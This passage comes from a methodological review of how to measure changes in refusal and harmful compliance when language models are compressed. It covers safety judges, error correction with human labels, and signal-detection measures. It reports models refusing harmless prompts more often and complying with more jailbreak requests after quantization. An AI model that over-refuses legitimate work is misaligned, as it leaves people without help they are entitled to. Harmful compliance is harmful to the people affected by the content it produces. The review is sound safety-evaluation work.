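*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which reports the worst results, compared four safety classifiers with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreak attempts. On balanced samples, the classifiers' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another judge had already labelled all these replies harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals, so the result applies to hard cases. Accuracy should be higher on a test with plain requests, but the classifiers may still be unreliable for a compressed model that produces many borderline replies.

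### Prompted language models

A prompted model's label for an odd reply depends first on its instructions. Broadwater's instructions require an explicit refusal, and safe replies without one are classed as "non_refusal", which counts as a failure. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead counts an on-topic reply without usable details as a refusal, so a vague, harmless answer to a harmful request is a safety failure in the first study and a success in the second. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tells its judge to label garbled text "not refused" unless the reply clearly refuses.

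With suitable instructions, a capable model can recognise soft refusals well. When asked whether each of 77 non-compliant replies declined implicitly, the judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched human labels on 98.7% of them. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly applied their default definition of safety, even when the prompt gave them another.

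Small judges are less dependable. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, people reviewed 500 replies that a 4-billion-parameter judge had called refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* found that small open judges also made the opposite error, missing refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. In the same study, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 were poor judges of their own families, labelling nearly all of those families' replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a stronger judge did not. This makes it a bad idea to have the uncompressed baseline label replies from its own compressed build, even though doing so would save memory.

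The table separates errors that these studies document from those one would expect from how each judge works.

| Reply | Keyword detector | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft refusal | Documented: counted as not refused | Documented: HarmBench's classifier is usually right | Documented: small judges often miss it, and some instructions count it as a failure |
| Refusal after a long preamble | Expected: missed if only the opening is searched | Expected: false alarm if the preamble repeats harmful details | Expected: usually right, given the whole reply |
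| Repetition loop | Documented: counted as not refused, unless it repeats a listed phrase | Expected: Llama Guard may say unsafe, as documented for single-letter answers | Documented: depends on the instructions |
| Single-letter answer | Expected: counted as not refused | Documented: Llama Guard often says unsafe | Expected: a guess, unless the instructions cover it |
| Disclaimer followed by harmful content | Expected: counted as refused, as documented for harmless answers with disclaimers | Expected: usually caught, though added harmless text can hide it (documented for WildGuard) | Expected: small judges may call it a refusal |

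### Refused, unsafe and fulfilled

Not every disagreement between judges is an error. "Did the model refuse?", "Is the reply unsafe?" and "Did the reply fulfil the request?" are different questions. Suppose someone asks for a phishing email that poses as a bank:

| Reply | Refused? | Unsafe? | Fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No | No |
| A general explanation of phishing | No | No | No |
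| Abuse aimed at an ethnic group | No | Yes | No |
| "I shouldn't do this", then a working email | No | Yes | Yes |
| The letter "C" | No | No | No |

Llama Guard labels a reply unsafe if it falls into one of its hazard categories. SORRY-Bench's judge counts a request as fulfilled if the reply contains content that directly helps with it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both on models fine-tuned on general instructions, where incoherence was unlikely to be a problem. The fulfilment rate was generally higher than the unsafe rate, and for Llama-3.2-1B the two sometimes moved in opposite directions during training, so a study could accurately report either trend depending on which judge it used.

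Refusal is usually the easiest of the three for judges to agree on. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual study, three judges agreed about refusal on 97.7% of 354 replies from Google's Gemini. Yet replacing one judge with another in the pilot raised the measured overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. The second judge flagged 147 of the 152 replies that the first judge had labelled unsafe, plus 266 others, which suggests it required less practical detail before calling a reply unsafe.

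A stricter or looser threshold distorts a comparison less than a single rate, because it affects both sides. In the same pilot, the main difference between two kinds of prompt was 11.5 points under one judge and 9.9 under the other. The effect on both sides is similar only if they contain similar numbers of borderline replies, and compression can change those numbers.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) measured such a change in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Running fewer experts makes the model faster without changing its stored weights. Under a jailbreak that forbids refusals, cutting Qwen1.5-MoE from four experts per token to three raised Llama Guard's unsafe rate by 18.4 points. Two people who didn't know which version had written each reply found a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful replies,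 or 17.0 points if partial help was included. The three-expert version gave more partial answers, and Llama Guard classified 89 to 97% of those as harmful.

Qwen1.5-MoE became less safe by all of these measures. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the result depends more on whether partial help counts as unsafe. Unsafe replies rose by 6.6 points under Llama Guard's ratings. Under human ratings, they rose by 4.7 points with partial help included, but by only 2.5 points without it, which could be chance. Another test on Qwen1.5-MoE hid the harmful request among unrelated tasks. Llama Guard's ratings showed almost no change (−0.2 points), while those from HarmBench's classifier showed a 7.8-point rise on the same replies.

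### Choosing the judges

A safety comparison should use at least two judges that are built differently, and people should read the replies on which the judges disagree. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* recommends mixing judges from different model families, after finding that its two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The tester should also decide beforehand which of the three questions the comparison should answer, since a refusal judge and a harm judge will disagree about some replies even when both are right.

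Counting how often the judges disagree can reveal a problem before anyone reads the replies. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, the keyword detector and the classifier disagreed on between 2 and 6 of 200 replies with the full cache, and on between 38 and 40 with the compressed one. This jump suggests that the replies have changed in a way that at least one judge can't classify reliably. Someone would have to read at most 46 of the 400 replies to find out which.

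Some pairs of judges make the same mistake. A keyword detector finds no refusal in the letter "C", and Llama Guard may label it unsafe, so both count it as a safety failure and human reviewers who read only the disagreements never see it. If a compressed model produces a lot of broken text, one of the judges should therefore be a prompted model with a label for incoherent replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, even judges of different construction sometimes agreed almost unanimously on labels that people rejected, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

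## Correcting a judge's error with human labels

If people label a sample of the replies, the tester can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the measured refusal rate. Comparing a build with its baseline is harder, because the judge may make different mistakes on the two models. Abbas and colleagues wrote this problem as an equation and used 100 human-labelled replies to estimate how much of their measured shift was real.

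### The measurement model

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that labels each reply as a refusal or not. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Specificity, c, is the share of all other replies that it correctly labels as something else. "True" here means the label that careful human readers would give. If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate m is

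m = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

The first part counts the refusals that the judge recognises, and the second counts the other replies that it mistakes for refusals. Abbas and colleagues apply the equation separately at each level of compression, so s, c and r can all change. With 0 for the baseline and 1 for the build, the measured shift is

m₁ − m₀ = (s₀ + c₀ − 1) × (r₁ − r₀) + (s₁ − s₀) × r₁ − (c₁ − c₀) × (1 − r₁)

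To derive this, suppose the judge made errors on the build's replies at the same rates as on the baseline's. It would then measure a rate of s₀ × r₁ + (1 − c₀) × (1 − r₁). Subtracting m₀ from this rate gives the first term, and subtracting this rate from m₁ gives the other two.

The first term is the true change multiplied by s₀ + c₀ − 1, which lies between 0 and 1 for any judge that does better than chance. Constant error can therefore shrink a real change, but it can't create one or reverse its direction. Epidemiologists call this kind of error non-differential misclassification, and *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same bias towards no effect in medical trials.

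The other two terms are zero unless the judge's error changes with compression. How much a change in sensitivity or specificity matters depends on the build's true refusal rate. In a model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts, a ten-point drop in sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 9 points, while a ten-point drop in specificity raises it by 1. A change in specificity matters more for TinyLlama-1.1B, one of the models in the study, which had a refusal rate of 1.2% before compression, as measured by the detector.

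The invented cases below all use a specificity of 0.95.

| Case | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured refusal rate | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error, real loss | 90% → 80% | 0.90 → 0.90 | 81.5% → 73.0% | −8.5 |
| Changing error, no loss | 90% → 90% | 0.98 → 0.80 | 88.7% → 72.5% | −16.2 |
| Changing error, real gain | 80% → 85% | 0.95 → 0.85 | 77.0% → 73.0% | −4.0 |

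In the "no loss" case, the judge measures 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.887 for the baseline and 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.725 for the build. In the last case, the model has become safer, but the judge's uncorrected scores would show a loss of safety.

Two studies give good reason to doubt that a judge's error stays constant. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), two judges agreed less often about replies from the fine-tuned models whose writing had become less fluent. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic judge that detects made-up facts and scored 0.916 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of overall accuracy. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompt wordings was 9.3 points using the judge's labels and 2.3 points using the reference labels. The reference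 labels came from another language model, but the example shows how a judge with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison.

### Correcting a rate when the errors are known

Solving the measurement equation for r gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for faulty tests:

r = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the build in the "no loss" case, this gives (0.725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%, which is the true rate. The correction works only because the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from the build's own replies. A tester who had checked the judge only on the baseline's replies would use 0.98 and get 72.6%, a false loss of 17.4 points, which is larger than the uncorrected 16.2.

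*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the formula separately within each group when the error may differ between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

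Using separate error rates removed most of that bias, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Even a fairly good judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, needs about 200 human labels to bring the interval for one rate below 10 points when the measured rate is 30%, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). This figure assumes an unlimited supply of automatically labelled replies.

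Prediction-powered inference is another correction that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of a model's replies, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's rate on the full set. Suppose the judge classifies 72.5% of all replies as refusals. In a random sample of 100, it classifies 72 as refusals and people classify 89. The corrected rate is 72.5 − (72 − 89) = 89.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It still needs a labelled sample from each model, because the judge's error may change with compression.

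### How Abbas and colleagues labelled and reweighted the replies

Two people independently labelled 100 of the study's replies, 90 of them to AdvBench prompts and 10 to safe prompts from XSTest. They saw only the prompt and the reply, so they did not know which replies came from a compressed model. They then settled their disagreements.

The researchers deliberately chose a hard sample. It favoured replies on which the keyword detector and Llama Guard disagreed, and it included 20 refusals that the researchers already knew the detector missed, either because they contained curly apostrophes or because they began after the first 200 characters. On the 90 AdvBench replies, the original detector found 33.3% of the refusals, and a version that corrected both faults found 80.0%.

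Those figures describe the sample and can't be used as error rates for the whole test. Across all the AdvBench replies, the original detector flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected one, so its faults were much rarer overall than in the sample. The corrected detector's sensitivity and specificity on the sample are both 0.80. With those values, the Rogan-Gladen formula would change the measured 4.7-point fall in refusal to 4.7 / 0.60 = 7.8 points.

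A procedure called two-phase sampling avoids this problem. It has four steps:

1. Run two automatic judges on every reply. The corrected detector says refusal or not, and Llama Guard says safe or unsafe, which sorts the replies into four groups, or strata.
2. Have people label a sample from each stratum.
3. Calculate the share of refusals among the human labels in each stratum.
4. Multiply each share by the size of its stratum at each level of compression, and add up the results.

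In this invented example, people have already labelled the samples.

| Stratum | Refusals according to people | Share of baseline replies | Share of build replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: refusal; classifier: safe | 95% | 50% | 44% |
| Detector: refusal; classifier: unsafe | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Detector: no refusal; classifier: safe | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Detector: no refusal; classifier: unsafe | 5% | 35% | 37% |

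The refusal rate measured by the detector fell 6 points, from 55% to 49%. The reweighted estimate fell 4 points, from 56.25% for the baseline (0.95 × 50 + 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.05 × 35) to 52.25% for the build. The estimated fall is smaller because many of the replies that left the top stratum moved to one where people still label 40% of replies as refusals. The tester can include as many disputed replies in the sample as they like, because each stratum's weight comes from the full set.

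### What the correction changed

These are the study's results for all eight models together. The last row is 100% minus the two estimates above it.

| Measure | 16 bits | 4 bits (NF4) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, reweighted human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, reweighted human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |
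| Neither, reweighted human labels | 8.4% | 9.4% | +1.0 |

The last two rows account for 3.6 of the 4.7 points that the detector reports. The other 1.1 points are the detector error already mentioned, or about 46 of the 4,160 replies at each level.

Counting every lost refusal as a successful attack would therefore overstate the rise in harmful compliance by about 80%. Even after the correction, there is still a loss of safety. When WildGuard was used instead of Llama Guard to form the strata, refusal fell by 3.9 points and harmful compliance rose by 3.0.

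Individual models differ widely from these averages. Measured with the corrected detector, refusal fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B, which accounts for about half of the pooled fall, and changed by no more than 1.2 points in four of the eight models. The corrected estimates apply to the pooled set, and 100 labels are too few to produce such estimates for each model.

### How far the human labels can be trusted

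The two annotators often disagreed. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the share of replies on which two people agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Abbas and colleagues report 0.380 for their four classes and 0.425 for refusal against everything else. If each annotator had called half the replies refusals, a kappa of 0.425 would mean that they agreed on about 71 of the 100 replies.

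Other studies have done better. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two annotators agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in 183 of 185 cases, a kappa of 0.946. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the classifier, had three annotators and reports 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harmful replies, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

The difficult sample probably explains part of the gap. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 93 of 100 randomly chosen replies, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from two classes that are easy to confuse. Very small models may also write more replies that fit no class well.

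Settling disagreements produces one label per reply, but two other annotators might have settled them differently. This matters most if compression makes ambiguous replies more common, because the shift then depends on which way the annotators lean. A tester can check this by calculating the shift separately from each annotator's original labels. Crayton did this with two language models as raters, and one contrast was 7.0 points with the first and 10.7 with the second. Crayton also counted how many labels would have to change to erase each result, and found that the 2.3-point difference depended on only 7 out of 600.

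### The assumption that the strata stay the same

With so few labels, Abbas and colleagues had to pool them across levels of compression. They assumed, for example, that people would find the same share of refusals among a compressed model's "no refusal, safe" replies as among the original's. A compressed model that switched to soft refusals would break this assumption, because more of its "no refusal, safe" replies would be refusals.

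They used a tipping-point analysis to measure how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If the true rate of harmful compliance within every stratum were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16, the estimated rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The estimated fall in refusal would disappear at a difference of 3.6 points.

The human labels can't rule out differences of that size. Using the 51 labelled replies from the 16-bit and 4-bit models, the researchers estimated the within-stratum difference in harmful compliance at 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from −23.1 to 31.0. The published interval for the overall rise, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrow only because it was calculated as if the assumption were true. The direction of the effect is better supported, because the corrected detector, Llama Guard and WildGuard all show the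 pooled models becoming less safe at 4 bits. But these judges could share some errors, and the 2.6-point estimate is much less certain than its interval suggests.

Pooling labels across the two models can also hide part of a real change. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 on both models, and true refusal falls from 60% to 40%. The judge reports 56% and 44%, a fall of 12 points, and the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the full 20. In the pooled labels, people find refusals in 80% of the replies that the judge called refusals and in 20% of the rest. Applying those shares to the judge's results for each model gives 53.6% and 46.4%, a fall of 7.2 points.

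The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge is equally likely to recognise a true refusal from either model, while pooling assumes that a given automatic label is equally likely to be correct for either model. If the judge is imperfect and the true refusal rate changes, these assumptions generally can't both hold. Lee and colleagues found the corresponding bias in simulations where the labelled and unlabelled replies had different true rates.

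With a single two-way judge, pooling cannot produce a larger shift than the judge's labels show. Abbas and colleagues used four strata, which makes a larger shift possible, but pooling may still explain some of the reduction from 4.7 to 3.6 points. If so, compression did more damage than their corrected estimate shows.

### Which replies to label first

Labelling more replies at random would be a slow way to test the assumption. With 51 labels, the interval for the within-stratum difference extends about 27 points either side of the estimate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so narrowing it to 2.6 points either side would take roughly 5,500 labels, about two-thirds of all the 16-bit and 4-bit replies.

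Abbas and colleagues suggest having people label the replies whose automatic label changes between the two models, at both levels of compression. Across their eight models, the corrected detector's label changed on about 370 pairs of replies, so people would have to read about 740 replies. These pairs account for all of the detector's measured shift, because a prompt whose two replies get the same label adds nothing to it. Reading both replies also shows directly whether the model's behaviour changed or only its wording.

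The unchanged pairs need a smaller random sample, in case the judge missed a real change. Suppose a test has 520 prompts and the detector's label changes on 80 of them, with 60 refusals lost and 20 gained. The measured fall is 40 / 520, or 7.7 points. People read all 80 pairs and find a net loss of 30 refusals. They also read 100 of the 440 unchanged pairs and find a net loss of 1, which stands for 4.4 in the full set. The corrected fall is 34.4 / 520, or 6.6 points, and it doesn't depend on the judge making the same errors on both models. (A single label in the random sample can move the result by nearly a point, so 100 pairs may be too few if the corrected shift is small.)

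After the changed pairs, the most useful replies to read are those on which two judges disagree. The tester should record each reply's chance of selection so that the estimate can be reweighted. Some replies should still be chosen at random throughout, because a judge can be confident and wrong, and a sample of only its uncertain cases would miss those errors. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a sampling rule that mixes a preference for uncertain cases with uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that choosing cases by the model's uncertainty can give a less precise estimate than sampling uniformly.

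## Measuring over-refusal together with harmful compliance

A model may refuse more harmful prompts because its judgement is better or because it is more reluctant to answer in general, so a comparison also needs the refusal rate on harmless prompts, preferably ones that look harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 uncompressed open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.40, so a moderate relationship remains possible. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.30% of harmful ones, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%). Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%), which shows that a model can refuse many harmless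 prompts and still be unsafe.

### Four joint patterns

Compared with the baseline, a build's two refusal rates can move in four combinations.

| Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The build is more reluctant in general |
| Down | Down | The build is more willing in general |
| Down | Up | The build separates harmful from harmless less well, or its text has broken down |
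| Up | Down | The build separates them better, if the result survives a check of the judge and of chance |

After Abbas and colleagues compressed SmolLM2-360M to 4 bits, it refused both harmful and safe prompts less often. Its refusal rate fell by 9.8 percentage points on AdvBench's harmful instructions and by 7.2 points on XSTest's safe prompts.

An apparent improvement in both harmful compliance and over-refusal deserves more suspicion, because ordinary compression isn't designed to improve a model's judgement. Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 2.3 points fewer harmful jailbreak prompts than its baseline and refused 6.4 points fewer safe XSTest prompts, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The same build was also more likely to continue a harmful reply when the test supplied the beginning, so it would be wrong to call it safer.

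When both rates move in the same direction, the build may still have become better or worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The sizes of the two changes matter, but comparing them in percentage points can mislead, because a general change in reluctance to answer moves a rate near 50% much more than a rate near 0% or 100%.

### Discrimination and the threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, can give separate measures of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. The theory treats the model as if it scored each request for apparent harm and refused when the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless requests. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same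 width, the refusal rates for the two groups determine how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies.

The calculation uses z-scores. For a share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If H is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

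d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 if the model refuses both kinds of prompt equally often. The second, c, is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means the model refuses even requests that look less harmful.

For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises the two rates to 93% and 31% but leaves d′ at about 2.

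### Worked example: Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits

For example, Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of 400 harmful WildJailbreak prompts before compression to 4 bits and 34.8% after. If every unfulfilled request counts as a refusal, H, the refusal rate on harmful prompts, rises from 55.0% to 65.2%. F, the refusal rate on the 210 harmless prompts in the same style, rises from 9.5% to 15.2%.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
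|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.13 | −1.31 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 4-bit build | 0.39 | −1.03 | 1.42 | 0.32 |

The build became more reluctant to answer. Its threshold fell by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, while discrimination hardly changed. Had F stayed at 9.5%, d′ would have risen to 1.70 and the build would have looked like a real improvement.

Simple subtraction gives a more favourable result, with the gap between the two refusal rates widening from 45.5 to 50.0 points. A lower threshold for refusing would be enough to widen the gap, even without better judgement, because the harmful rate started near 50% and would change more than the other rate.

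Based on the numbers of prompts whose labels changed, a rough 95% interval for the change in c is −0.39 to −0.16, so the fall in the threshold is unlikely to be due to chance. The corresponding interval for the change in d′ is about −0.25 to +0.22, which is consistent with a modest gain or loss in discrimination.

Several approximations lie behind these figures:

- Some unfulfilled requests may have received an incoherent or evasive reply and not a refusal.
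- The two sets used different rules for mixed replies. Partial help with a harmful request counted as fulfilment, but a partial refusal of a harmless one counted as refusal.
- Some of the "harmful" prompts are mild, as Kaya notes, so fulfilling them isn't always a mistake. This lowers d′ for both models.
- Real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width, and two refusal rates can't test that assumption.
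- The comparison on harmless prompts was exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017.

The same calculation works for two other 4-bit builds in the study. MXFP4 is another 4-bit number format. The harmful prompts for Qwen3-4B come from a development set of 200.

| Build | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | 55.0% → 71.0% | 9.5% → 14.3% | 1.44 → 1.62 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
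| Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | 76.5% → 66.5% | 21.0% → 12.4% | 1.53 → 1.58 | 0.04 → 0.36 |

Qwen3-4B shifted in nearly the opposite direction from Llama-3.2-3B. Its threshold rose, so it helped more with both harmful and harmless requests. The size of that change is probably exaggerated, because harmful fulfilment rose only 3.8 points on the 400 held-out prompts and the rise wasn't significant after correction. For the MXFP4 build, the estimated gain in d′ is too small to distinguish from chance with 210 harmless prompts.

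### XSTest results in small models

An average across models can hide large changes in over-refusal. Abbas and colleagues gave XSTest's 250 safe prompts to all eight of their models and used WildGuard to label the replies. The pooled refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. No single model's rate changed significantly at 8 bits, but four did at 4 bits, with two rates rising and two falling.

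| Model at 4 bits | Change in refusal of AdvBench (points) | Change in refusal of safe XSTest prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |

After compression, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 56 more of the 250 safe prompts than before, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 38 fewer. Someone who ran only AdvBench would have concluded that compression had barely changed the first three models.

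Over-refusal fell sharply in Qwen2.5-1.5B while refusal of harmful prompts barely moved, but this could reflect a higher threshold for refusing rather than better judgement. Before compression, the model refused 519 of AdvBench's 520 instructions. These instructions are so easy for it that the threshold could rise a long way before many of those refusals disappeared. Harder harmful prompts might have shown a substantial loss.

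Rates this close to 100% also make d′ unstable. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost four refusals on AdvBench, which lowered z(H) by 0.55, while a net change of 41 prompts in Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B moved z(H) by only 0.27. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common fix is to add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total before calculating the rate. This only makes z finite, and a test with harder prompts gives more information.

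The XSTest figures also depend on a single judge, WildGuard. Human annotators labelled only eight of the replies it judged on this set, and agreed with it on seven. WildGuard has no label for incoherent text, so broken replies may account for part of the rise in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two columns of the table aren't fully comparable either, because the AdvBench labels came from the corrected keyword detector and the two sets of prompts differ in style. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts would have been a closer match. Abbas and colleagues also used WildGuard to label the replies to those prompts, but didn't analyse the results.

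### Low-bit caches and the limits of "both worsen"

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that over-refusal and harmful compliance can both rise in the same model. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, they tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, storing the key-value cache in fewer bits but leaving the weights unchanged. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

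Converting these results to d′ raises a problem with that reading. The uncompressed Yi model refused 153 of the 200 unsafe prompts (76.5%), which gives a d′ of 2.78. With the 2-bit cache, it complied with 84 of those 153 prompts and still refused 69. It may also have refused some of the 47 unsafe prompts it had answered before, so its total refusals lie between 69 and 116 (34.5% to 58.0%). Both rates are far below its 85.2% refusal rate on safe prompts, so d′ falls to between −1.44 and −0.84.

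A model that could not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones would refuse both equally often, and its d′ would be 0. A negative d′ means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The same calculation gives a negative d′ for all eleven models at 2 bits. A coarser cache seems unlikely to reverse the refusal pattern of eleven different models, so the labels are the first thing to check.

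Xu and colleagues labeled each reply using WildGuard's refusal field, which allows only refusal or compliance. They don't report a coherence check for the 2-bit XSTest replies, though one is needed because Yi's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 5.3 to 225. Qwen-2.5-7B degraded similarly at 4 bits, where its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. WildGuard labeled 97.2% of that model's replies to XSTest's safe prompts as refusals, and only 10.0% of its replies to AdvBench's harmful prompts.

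WildGuard takes both the request and the reply as input, so it may label broken text as a refusal when the request is harmless and as compliance when the request is harmful. That would explain the negative values, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

The human check can't resolve this question. Annotators agreed with WildGuard on 94.0% of 200 replies, but none of those replies came from Yi, and the annotators were instructed to label garbled text as refusal.

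In one of the study's experiments, the researchers concluded that WildGuard had labelled garbled text as refusal. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B complied with 16 harmful prompts when only the keys in the cache were compressed, but apparently refused them when the values were compressed too. The apparent refusals averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2, compared with 1,137 characters and 2.7 for the compliant replies.

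Milder compression gives more useful evidence. With a 3-bit cache, Mistral-Small-24B's perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 12.0. Its refusal rate rose from 63.4% to 78.1% on HarmBench, but also from 12.0% to 22.4% on XSTest's safe prompts. Combining the two sets gives a d′ of 1.52 before compression and 1.53 after, while c falls from 0.42 to −0.01. These values are rough because HarmBench and XSTest differ in style, but they suggest that the model became more likely to refuse overall, with little change in its ability to tell harmful prompts from safe ones.

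The study's main measure, the share of the baseline's refusals that turn into compliance, makes such shifts harder to see because it ignores changes in the other direction. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 of its 328 AdvBench refusals (15.2%), a result that the paper's summary highlights. But the model's overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so it must have gained 44 refusals on other prompts. A comparison should therefore report refusals gained and lost separately, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

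### Choosing the harmless prompts

The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in everything except intent. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 16.8% of XSTest's plain, safe questions, almost the same as the baseline's 17.2%. If those were the only harmless prompts in the test, d′ would rise from 1.07 to 1.35, suggesting that the build had become better at recognising harm. But the build also refused more of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, which shows that it had become more reluctant to answer requests in that style, including legitimate ones.

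WildJailbreak supplies a matched set for jailbreak prompts, and XSTest's safe and unsafe halves suit plain requests. If a harmful set has no harmless counterpart, the tester can write one by removing the harm from each request and keeping the topic and wording as close as possible to the original. Someone other than the writer should confirm that a good model ought to answer the new prompts, because a questionable prompt would make a reasonable refusal count as an error.

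The same definition of refusal, including the rule for partial answers, should apply to both the harmful and harmless sets. Incoherent replies to harmless questions should also have their own class, because they aren't over-refusals.

Test sets often contain fewer harmless prompts than harmful ones, which limits how precisely they can measure discrimination. In the Llama-3.2-3B example, the 210 harmless prompts contribute about four-fifths of the statistical variance in the change in d′, because there are fewer of them and because their refusal rate is far from 50%, so a difference of a few replies changes z more. Using four times as many harmful prompts would narrow the interval only from about ±0.24 to ±0.22, while using four times as many harmless prompts would narrow it to about ±0.15.

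## Fixing the decoding and serving settings

The program that runs a model has settings for how it picks words, how long a reply may be, how it formats the prompt and how many prompts it processes at once. If one of these differs between a build and its baseline, its effect becomes part of the measured shift. Some settings can distort the result even when both models use the same values.

Published studies use very different decoding and serving settings. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often uncompressed models change their decisions when given the same request again. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested how compressed models respond to stereotypes. The table compares their settings with those of two studies from earlier sections.

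| Study | Temperature | Replies per prompt | Longest reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
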